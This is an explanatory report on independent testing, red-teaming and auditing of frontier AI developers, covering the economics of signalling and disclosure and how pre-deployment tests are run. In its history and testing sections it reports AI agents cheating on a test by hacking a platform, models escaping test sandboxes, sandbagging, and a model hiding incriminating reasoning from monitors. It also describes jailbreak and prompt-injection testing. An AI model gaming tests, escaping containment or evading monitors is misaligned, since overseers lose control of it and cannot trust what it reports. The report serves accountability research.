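# Independent AI testing and red-teaming as a way for companies to earn trust

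## What is independent AI testing, and why do companies invite it?

In independent AI testing, people outside a company who did not help build its AI system examine the system or the company itself. The examiners may be a nonprofit research group, a government institute, a cybersecurity firm or a few specialists such as virologists. Some ask a model questions and score the answers, some try to trick it into misbehaving, and some read a company's internal records to check its safety claims. Ordinary firms that sell AI products invite this testing, and so do frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that build models at or near the most capable level.

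Most of this testing has been voluntary for frontier developers. They usually explain it by saying both that outsiders find faults insiders miss and that people believe outsiders more readily than they believe the company.

### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on an everyday equivalent, a vacuum cleaner battery that an independent laboratory has tested to make sure it won't catch fire. AI evaluations similarly follow a set procedure and end with a measurement. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests how well a model handles virology problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of tasks a model can finish, based on how long they would take a skilled person. OpenAI's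 *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists both tests among the outside work on GPT-5.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A bank does something similar when it hires a person to break into its own branch. The tester has no fixed list of questions and keeps changing the approach until one works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes techniques such as holding long conversations that gradually weaken a model's refusals, or asking a forbidden chemistry question with the compound written in an unusual notation. Results depend heavily on the tester's skill, so two red teams can report quite different findings about the same model.

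An audit examines a company's systems, records and practices against a claim or a standard, as an accountant does when checking a firm's books each year. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, someone has to set the requirements before the audit starts. Frontier AI has no settled technical standards for testing the most capable models, so an auditor often has to measure the company against its own published promises. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Frontier AI Auditing* by defining a frontier audit as checking whether the company's safety claims are true and judging its practices against whatever relevant standards exist, both with deep access to non-public information. They wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, by that definition, did not exist yet. News reports and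 company announcements use the word "audit" much more loosely.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets a requirement. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page from the former international association of accreditation bodies, gives the example of a food company certified for how it manages food safety. When a company makes the same statement about itself, it is called a declaration. A certificate conveys confidence but is not in itself a legal guarantee, according to an ISO note reproduced in the European data project Gaia-X's *Attestation*. So far, certificates mostly cover ordinary AI products.

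Assurance is the confidence that an outside check gives to people who rely on a company's claims. For example, a house buyer relies on assurance when they trust a surveyor's inspection of an attic they haven't seen. The term came from accountancy, and the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) extends it to the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is.

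The same guide distinguishes between trust, trustworthiness and justified trust. Trust is whether people trust an AI system, trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it, and justified trust is trust based on reliable evidence. If nobody hears about a careful test, a good system can go unused, which the guide counts as a lost opportunity. A weak test with good publicity is worse because it raises trust without making the system more trustworthy.

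### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify testing by the tester's relation to the system. In first-party testing, the provider tests its own system. In second-party testing, the tester is a customer, business partner or someone else with an interest in using the system, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before signing a contract. In third-party testing, the tester is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the system.

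ISO's definition of third-party testing is stricter than everyday usage. An outside consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, and so does an investor in the product. Similarly, one of the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum, however, counts the work of outside experts who design tests for a developer's internal use as third-party assessment. ISO's vocabulary would probably classify that work as first-party if the developer directs it.

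ISO's scheme also counts regulators' checks as second-party, because it treats regulators as standing in for users. Most writing on AI instead calls a government testing institute a third party, because it neither built the model nor belongs to the developer. This report uses the term in that broader sense.

Company staff can see nearly everything, but they have a reason to judge it favorably. Outside testers are more credible but often see very little. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators of frontier models had only the same access as ordinary users.

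### Whom the company wants to convince

Business customers need to know that a model will work as promised and doesn't carry hidden risks that they will be held responsible for. Few of them could check this alone, and a shared outside assessment saves each buyer from repeating the work. If a hospital's AI system harms someone, the hospital can also cite a recognised assessment as evidence that it took reasonable care, though the law on what counts as reasonable care with AI is unsettled.

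Some insurers have excluded AI-related harm from their policies because the risks are new, possibly enormous and poorly described. Standardised audit results would give insurers the more quantitative evidence they need to set premiums. Kahn reports that an insurer covering a large firm that runs key processes on AI could also require an audit as a condition of the policy. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has donated to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit that Brundage founded to promote audits.

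Investors worry about unknown liabilities. If a publicly traded developer doesn't have its risks assessed and an accident later drives down its share price, shareholders could sue. Regulators want to know whether the company has met the requirements that apply to it, and they may need the full report where everyone else gets a summary.

The public is harder to serve because hardly anyone will read a test methodology. People need a plain conclusion, a clear account of what the test did not cover, and a reason to believe whoever ran it. Accountants have long struggled with this. Much of the public thinks a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that.

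A company's own staff also need to know that a safety concern will reach someone who doesn't have a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, and AVERI says that its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers. These few donations suggest that some insiders doubt the internal checks, but they are weak evidence of what staff in general want.

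One test rarely suits all of these people. A light check that reduces uncertainty may be enough for a buyer choosing between two products. Someone who suspects the company of hiding things needs an examination that could catch deception, which requires far more time and access.

### Finding faults and showing trustworthiness

OpenAI says it invites outside assessments both to "protect against blind spots" and to "foster trust".

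The evidence for the first motive is fairly solid. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a copy of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods because few of them had the computing infrastructure to repeat the experiment. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had turned others down. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found safety problems that developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. Outsiders find problems that developers miss partly because close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and partly because the company deciding whether a model is safe enough also loses money by waiting.

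The second motive is public accountability. Anthropic says it wants this but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An outsider can instead review the secret material and publish a reasoned conclusion. This should also help careful companies compete, because without outside checks a careless developer can make the same safety claims at lower cost.

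These motives often lead companies to run the same test, but a company looking for faults hopes the test will find failures, while one looking for publicity hopes to pass. A developer two months from a launch that mainly wants to find faults will bring in the most inventive attackers it can find now, while there is time to make changes, and give them a version of the model with the safeguards switched off as well as the normal one. If it mainly wants a good announcement, it only needs a well-known tester to run an agreed list of tests on the finished product.

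A company can fix a fault that testers find without telling anyone, but to earn trust it needs to publish some kind of report. The report is more convincing if it includes the embarrassing findings.

Cybersecurity has found a partial way to manage this. In penetration testing, a client pays experts to attack its computer systems, and they work through the weaknesses together without treating the exercise as a single pass or fail. This works well for finding faults, but it is less useful to outsiders who want to know how serious the faults were, because the client usually keeps the report private. Finding faults is also never entirely separate from protecting a reputation. The UK government's guide, for example, recommends looking for risks partly because doing so avoids bad publicity.

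### A short history

OpenAI began bringing in outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Among them was an Alignment Research Center team that later became METR. The team had early access to several versions of the model but could not train it further, and it never saw the version that OpenAI released. The work was closer to a trial run for an audit than to an actual audit, because the team was under a nondisclosure agreement, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal expectation that its findings would affect the release.

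Governments also began testing models in 2024. That August, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. It worked with its British counterpart.

In 2025 outsiders began to publish reviews of the companies' reasoning as well as scores for their models. METR published a summary of its gpt-oss review in October and, days later, a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count the Anthropic review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of the four levels of rigour they propose. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's systems. Still, some developers' public reports mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

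Then, in autumn 2026, independent testing became central to the AI industry. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test, and that Anthropic's models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments into other organisations' systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. By the end of the month six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors, and they have since agreed to hire them by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Evaluators had worked for years in what CNBC's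 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) called a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. Now a few small groups, most of them nonprofits, were expected to address the public's fears about the world's most capable models.

### Who picks the examiner

The company usually chooses its outside assessors, decides how much they see, and sometimes pays them. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, assessors sign nondisclosure agreements and need its approval before they publish, which it describes as a check on confidentiality and accuracy. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* carried a report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what assessors could publish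 because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic had become more flexible by then. Experts were also concerned that both companies choose who assesses them.

Independent testing can depend on a company's invitation even when the company acts in good faith. The evidence is secret and sits on the company's computers, so where no law compels access, the company has to grant it. But an evaluator that relies on being invited has to wonder whether a harsh report will lose it the next invitation, and readers of a favourable report have to wonder whether that worry influenced it.

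Financial auditors have a version of this problem too, since the firms they audit pay them. But public authorities set the rules for financial audits and can act against an auditor whose work is negligent or misleading. Brundage and colleagues recommended in January 2026 that policymakers create a similar body to oversee the auditors of frontier AI.

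## When does passing an outside test say anything about a company?

Passing an outside test is evidence about a company only if a worse company would have been less likely to pass. Economists worked out most of the implications in the 1970s and 1980s, in work on used cars, job applicants and boxes of apples, and their arguments apply fairly well to AI testing.

### Why a careful company needs someone else's word

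*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) starts with used cars. The owner of a car knows from driving it whether it is a lemon, American slang for a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

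In one version the whole market disappears. Suppose the quality of cars spreads evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because at any lower price the average car on offer is still worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer.

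An AI company's customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one either. Akerlof's seller knows how good the car is, while a developer may not know how its own model will behave. But the developer does know how much time it gave its safety team and which warnings it overruled, and outsiders don't.

Akerlof listed some institutions that make up for buyers' ignorance. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets unhappy customers retaliate by not buying again, and a licence or diploma certifies a level of skill. Guarantees work well for washing machines but badly for the harms people fear most from frontier AI, because no refund would cover the damage and many of the victims would never have been customers. So a careful developer probably has to rely on something closer to a diploma.

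### What makes a test a signal

A signal is an action that lets outsiders learn something about a company because it would be costlier or riskier for a worse company. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used education to show why the difference in cost matters. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker 0.5, in money and effort, and teaches neither of them anything useful.

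Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, and each unit costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. An able worker who studies keeps 1.25, which is more than 1, but a less able worker who studies keeps only 0.5. Only able workers study, so the employer can identify them by the diploma. If the employer asks for only 0.8 units, a less able worker who studies keeps 1.2, so everyone studies and the employer can't use the diploma to pick out the able workers.

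An outside tester charges a careless AI company about as much as a careful one, so paying the fee doesn't show that a company is careful. The careless company does run a greater risk of a bad result, so inviting a tester can be a sign of care, but only if a careless company would have good reason to fear the report. It has no such reason if the test is easy or if it can bury the report.

Signals can also be wasteful. If half of Spence's workers are able and employers ignore education, everyone earns 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 that able workers keep after paying for their diplomas. Careful AI companies could likewise be worse off than without testing if they pay for tests only to be seen passing them, though a test that also finds faults is still useful.

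### Why silence is often not bad news

If good companies publish their results, it seems that nobody needs to make the others publish, because outsiders will infer from their silence that their results are bad. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made this argument with boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller's label may be vague but not false. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have printed "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, even if it is a monopolist with no repeat customers.

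On this reasoning, a developer that publishes no outside test of its model's hacking abilities has withheld a terrible result, and one that reports "no critical findings" had findings just short of critical.

The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, but the result requires that buyers can check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested studying the case where buyers can't verify how much data the salesman has, but left it open.

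Outsiders usually don't know whether an AI company that publishes no test results has been tested. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price. The explanation, which Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, restates along with later work, is that outsiders can't tell a seller with bad news from a seller with no news, so the seller with bad news can stay silent without being identified. An AI company that publishes nothing may have failed a test or may never have commissioned one, and if its agreement with the tester lets it leave a review unannounced, outsiders won't find out which.

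Punishing companies that hide results may do little to increase disclosure. Dye modelled sellers who must pay buyers damages if someone later discovers that they withheld information. In his model, larger damages lead sellers to disclose less often in a wide range of cases. Buyers take the possible damages into account, so they pay more when a seller discloses nothing, which makes withholding more attractive. This is less of a concern if the money goes to a regulator as a fine.

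In another of Milgrom's models, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. When a system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks) highlights five good scores, readers can reasonably assume that the other scores are no better than the worst of the five.

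In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players on the other side weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Hardly anyone gets repeated feedback on whether an AI company that kept quiet turned out to be dangerous.

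### Why a certifier may prefer to reveal little

The tester also has its own interests. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Lizzeri found that under certain conditions a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

In a simplified case, suppose buyers value products at anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, a seller whose product is worth 10 will pay at most 10 to be certified. The certifier's most profitable single fee is 50, which half of the sellers pay, so it earns an average of 25 per seller. Now suppose it gives every paying seller the same certificate and publishes nothing else. Buyers value a certified product at the average, 50, and assume that one without a certificate is worthless,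 so every seller will pay nearly 50. The certifier earns almost twice as much, although buyers learn nothing about which products are better.

Most evaluators of frontier models are nonprofits, so they are unlikely to follow this logic fully. It is also weaker when quality depends on the seller's effort, because sellers then have no incentive to invest in quality unless the certifier reveals something, according to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013). Still, brief verdicts are common in other industries. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, the American product-safety tester, typically give a pass or fail label and keep the exact results confidential. The same paper notes that Energy Star, a voluntary American label, shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the exact energy use. Testers may give short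 verdicts because readers want them, or because they suit both the tester and the company.

### Four conditions for an informative test

Based on these arguments, passing an outside test seems to be evidence about a company when a bad company would probably fail, companies can't hide failures, the testers report what they did and didn't examine, and the testers lose something by being wrong.

A test's difficulty matters even if the company publishes everything. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, describes a prosecutor who always wants a conviction, chooses how to investigate, and must by law report the full result. The judge starts out thinking there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. But the prosecutor can choose one that implicates all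 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so he thinks each of those 60 people is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and convicts them all. The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions without lying or hiding anything. A developer that chooses the tests together with its tester has similar freedom, so it matters how often a careless developer would have failed those tests.

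A company can rule out hidden failures only by giving up control over publication before it knows the test result. OpenAI kept that control in its 2025 terms, so when no report appears, outsiders can't tell why.

A test result needs a stated scope because, as Spence noted, a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others. A developer that does well on tests of whether its model helps people make biological weapons may still store the model where thieves can copy it. The scope should also include the audit's depth. In the scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues, an audit at the lower levels relies heavily on information from the company, while one at the highest level can rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two of their four levels aren't feasible yet. They also want conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them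 stop holding, because an audit of a fast-changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

The last condition, that the tester has something to lose, is the hardest to meet. Concern for its reputation may make an AI tester too lenient. If it raises a false alarm, the company will notice within a day and complain. If it passes a company that is quietly cutting corners, an accident may not happen for years, or at all, and nobody will go back to check. According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, legal scholars usually assume that long-established certifiers guard their reputations and are therefore almost always right, but have paid little attention to how certification markets actually work. Who pays the tester also matters, and experimenters have varied auditors' pay to find out how much.

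### What a pass is worth in numbers

Suppose half of all AI companies are sound, meaning they take the precautions they claim to take. A lenient test passes 95% of sound companies and 60% of unsound ones, and a strict test passes 90% of sound companies and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 companies, 475 sound and 300 unsound ones pass the lenient test, so a company that passes has a 475 in 775 chance of being sound, or 61%. On the strict test, 450 sound and 100 unsound companies pass, so the chance is 82%.

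This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(pass)

Now suppose each company can try up to three testers and publish only a pass. If the three results are independent, an unsound company fails the lenient test all three times with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so it gets a pass to publish 93.6% of the time. On the strict test, it gets one 48.8% of the time. Sound companies nearly always get one.

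| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound companies that pass on one try | 95% | 90% |
| Unsound companies that pass on one try | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that a company with a pass is sound, after one try | 61% | 82% |
| The same chance, if it could try three testers | 52% | 67% |

Readers who don't know about the failures will still believe that a company has a 61% chance of being sound if it passed the lenient test, or 82% if it passed the strict one. If companies get three tries, a published pass on the lenient test is almost no evidence of soundness. A strict pass is still some evidence, but a third of the companies that publish one are unsound, where readers expect fewer than a fifth.

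The damage in a single case can be far worse than these averages suggest. Suppose a company fails the strict test twice, passes on the third try, and publishes only the pass. Readers would put its chance of being sound at 82%, but they would put it at about 7% if they saw all three results.

Only 11% of the companies that fail are sound, whether the test is lenient or strict. If everyone knew that every company had taken the strict test, silence would therefore cut confidence that a company is sound from 50% to 11%. But if only one company in ten takes it, and nobody knows which, silence cuts confidence only to 48%. While testing is rare, a company can keep quiet about a bad result with little loss of public confidence.

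These figures also depend on how likely someone thought a company was to be sound before the test. Someone who thinks only one company in five is sound should be 53% confident in a company that passes a strict test and 28% confident in one that passes a lenient test. A suspicious public can therefore reasonably be unimpressed by a result that impresses a friendly one.

### Rating shopping

Credit ratings are a real example of companies trying several testers and publishing the best result. A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a debt is to be repaid, and since the 1970s the banks and firms that issue the debt have paid for it. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of the rating agency Moody's, as saying that a bank paid only if it got the rating it wanted, and that otherwise it could adjust the numbers or go to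 a competitor such as S&P.

Issuers had been able to shop around for ratings for decades, but ratings became inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the timing to assets becoming more complicated. In their model, every agency gives an honest, unbiased estimate. When an asset is simple, the agencies mostly agree, so issuers gain little by shopping around. When it is complex, the estimates vary more and the issuer publishes the highest, so published ratings are too high on average even though no agency has cheated. This is a theory of how inflation could arise, and they accept that other causes probably contributed.

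Skreta and Veldkamp also conclude that more competition between agencies makes the bias worse, while Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. The results seem to differ because Lizzeri's certifiers decide what to reveal about a product, whereas Skreta and Veldkamp's issuers see the ratings before choosing which to publish. If so, more AI testers will help readers only where the testers, not the developers, decide what is published.

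AI models resemble the complex assets more than the simple ones, because red teams' findings vary so much. But the worked example's assumption of independent results is too strong. Three testers who ran the same standard questions would mostly agree, and the figures would stay close to 61% and 82%. Frontier AI developers also have few capable testers to choose from. However, Brundage and colleagues say developers can influence the timing and scope of an assessment, so a developer may get much the same effect from one tester by narrowing the questions until the answer is good. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

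A company that fails a test, fixes the fault and passes a retest has used testing as intended. But unless the report mentions the earlier failures, outsiders can't tell that company from one that changed nothing and passed by luck on the third try.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to look more trustworthy than the evidence warrants. A company can do this without making a false statement, by passing a lenient test, describing it accurately in a long document, and putting "independently tested" in the headline. It can also happen unintentionally, when a marketing team writes up a narrow cybersecurity test as though it covered safety in general. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier auditing as a whole could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

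Defenders of weak tests can argue that these tests may improve a company's practices, whatever their effect on readers' beliefs. Some theory supports this. According to *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide quality even when it discloses only partial, noisy information, though quality stays lower than it would be if buyers knew everything.

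In the worked example, suppose a pass brings in £10 million of business. Becoming sound raises a company's chance of passing the lenient test from 60% to 95%, which is worth £3.5 million to it. The same improvement is worth £7 million on the strict test, so the lenient test gives the company half as much reason to improve. Shopping for a pass removes most of that incentive. With three tries at the lenient test, an unsound company passes at least once 94% of the time, so becoming sound is worth only about £0.6 million. With three tries at the strict test, it is still worth about £5 million.

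If a lenient test does push companies to improve, it also makes a pass more believable. If the share of sound companies rose from 50% to 60%, for example, a single lenient pass would justify 70% confidence that a company is sound, instead of 61%.

I would take the reply seriously for tests whose findings go to engineers with time to act on them. OpenAI's changes to its gpt-oss procedure after outside comments are a fair example, but that review made recommendations and had no pass mark. When a test has a pass mark, a company can study for it instead of fixing its practices. If half of all companies stay unsound but learn to pass the lenient test 90% of the time, a pass justifies only 51% confidence that a company is sound.

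## How do outsiders test a model, and what does a clean result show?

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its public release. For frontier models, it usually happens in the last few weeks before launch, on a nearly finished version. Most people who hear about it do so through a few paragraphs in the developer's system card.

### From scoping to publication

The company and the tester start by agreeing on a question. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model can do, tests of whether its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. It leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model will misbehave when nobody has asked it to. The choice of question determines the set-up. A fair comparison requires the same conditions for every model, but a tester who wants to know the worst a model could do should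 give it the best tools available. METR compares models on a shared set of tasks with a few standard tools, so its scores may understate what a model could do with tools built specially for it.

The tester then signs a nondisclosure agreement. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes all output from an unreleased model, any work by the tester that relies on that output, and the terms of the agreement. These restrictions loosen once the model is public, because a tester can repeat the experiments on the released version. But the released version normally has its safeguards on, so experiments that required turning them off are the hardest to repeat.

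Next the company gives testers an early version of the model, usually a checkpoint, which is a copy saved during training. Testers normally use it through an API, which lets their software send questions and receive answers while the model stays on the company's computers. If the company then continues training, customers may get a different model from the one tested. SecureBio had several checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* come from the checkpoint it understood to be the launch candidate and from a copy of that checkpoint without safeguards.

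The tester then tries to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A model that fails at a long task in a chat window may finish it with a harness, software that gives it tools, a way to keep notes and permission to retry. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking exercises when its harness summarized earlier work as the session got longer. When the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, raised the budget on a similar exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tested. So when a tester reports that a model couldn't do something dangerous, the finding applies to the harness and budget used, and an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

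Testers check safeguards by attacking them. According to OpenAI's playbook, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5. The institute's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that inserted the pattern at every turn of the conversation.

Test results also depend on the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, for 1,810 prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or a file. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attackers can try more than 15 times, and a safeguard that stops 99% of independent attempts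 still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

After the runs, the tester has to check whether the scores reflect the model's ability. Scores come out too high if the model exploits a flaw in the scoring or has already seen the questions. They come out too low if the model refuses to answer, can't complete a task because a file is missing, or deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging). SecureBio checks for leaks by keeping some questions entirely to itself and comparing the model's scores on those with its scores on the rest.

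The company then reviews the draft. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings, and it tells readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions. METR's formal terms for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were weaker, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone, and had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

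Finally, the company publishes a summary in its system card, and the amount of detail varies a lot. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the number of days that one outside tester had, the number of runs, and the tester's own doubts about the result. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported in one sentence of its summary that METR's testing was consistent with its view that the model poses a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. A reader can't tell from that sentence how thoroughly METR tested the model. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Separately from testing models, METR reviews some companies' written arguments about risk, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

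### What each kind of access can rule out

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three types. With black-box access, a tester can only send queries and read the responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to them. Black-box access covers several quite different arrangements.

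A tester can find out whether easy attacks work by sending ordinary queries to the finished product. If none do, casual misuse is probably difficult. But nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and testing through queries alone has been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

Ordinary queries also reveal little about a model's knowledge. If it refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell whether it could have. Developers can solve this by providing a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, and by switching off the filters that block certain topics. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off for its entire testing period. If a version like that fails a task despite serious efforts to get it to succeed, the tester has decent evidence that the model can't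 do it.

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes an argument that companies used to rely on heavily, that a model must be safe to release if it can't do dangerous things. Researchers expected this argument to stop working as scores rose, and in some fields it has. GPT-5.5 scored above every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For hacking, the case for releasing it therefore had to rest on safeguards and the model's own behaviour, which are both harder to test than ability.

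Testing without safeguards carries its own risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests run by two of its outside partners. It said some of these tests deliberately lower safeguards to measure underlying ability.

Some testers can also read the model's visible reasoning, the text it generates while working towards an answer. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given this access to METR and to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. The reasoning can show that a model noticed a hidden answer file or deliberately got a question wrong. But finding nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence than it used to be. OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could also underperform without its monitors noticing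 when OpenAI told it to.

Access to a model's internals lets a tester examine the numerical activity behind an answer, or retrain the model a little to see whether a hidden ability appears. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which these methods exposed dangerous abilities that queries missed. An outsider limited to queries also can't suppress the internal activity associated with being tested, as Anthropic's own staff did in behavioural tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), according to the company's *System Card* (2026).

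Companies have reason to be careful about giving testers access to a model's internals, because a tester could use them to reconstruct parts of the model, and leaked details of the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site. They also point out that information can be as useful as deeper access. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is easy for a company to give, but the tester has to take the company's word for it.

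### How long testers get

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of model evaluation. AEF-1, a standard written by a group of evaluators, says at least 20 are often necessary for a substantially new system. Published testing periods are mostly much shorter. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects many of them from system cards and METR's reports. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table adds two more recent figures from OpenAI's Astra system card and a SecureBio disclosure that NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes.

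| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
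| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or only about 15 business days, and the UK institute had 15% of the recommended time for Opus 4.6. These cases may not be typical, since many system cards don't give a testing period. They also don't show that testing periods are shrinking, because METR had only a week with two models in early 2025. But in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

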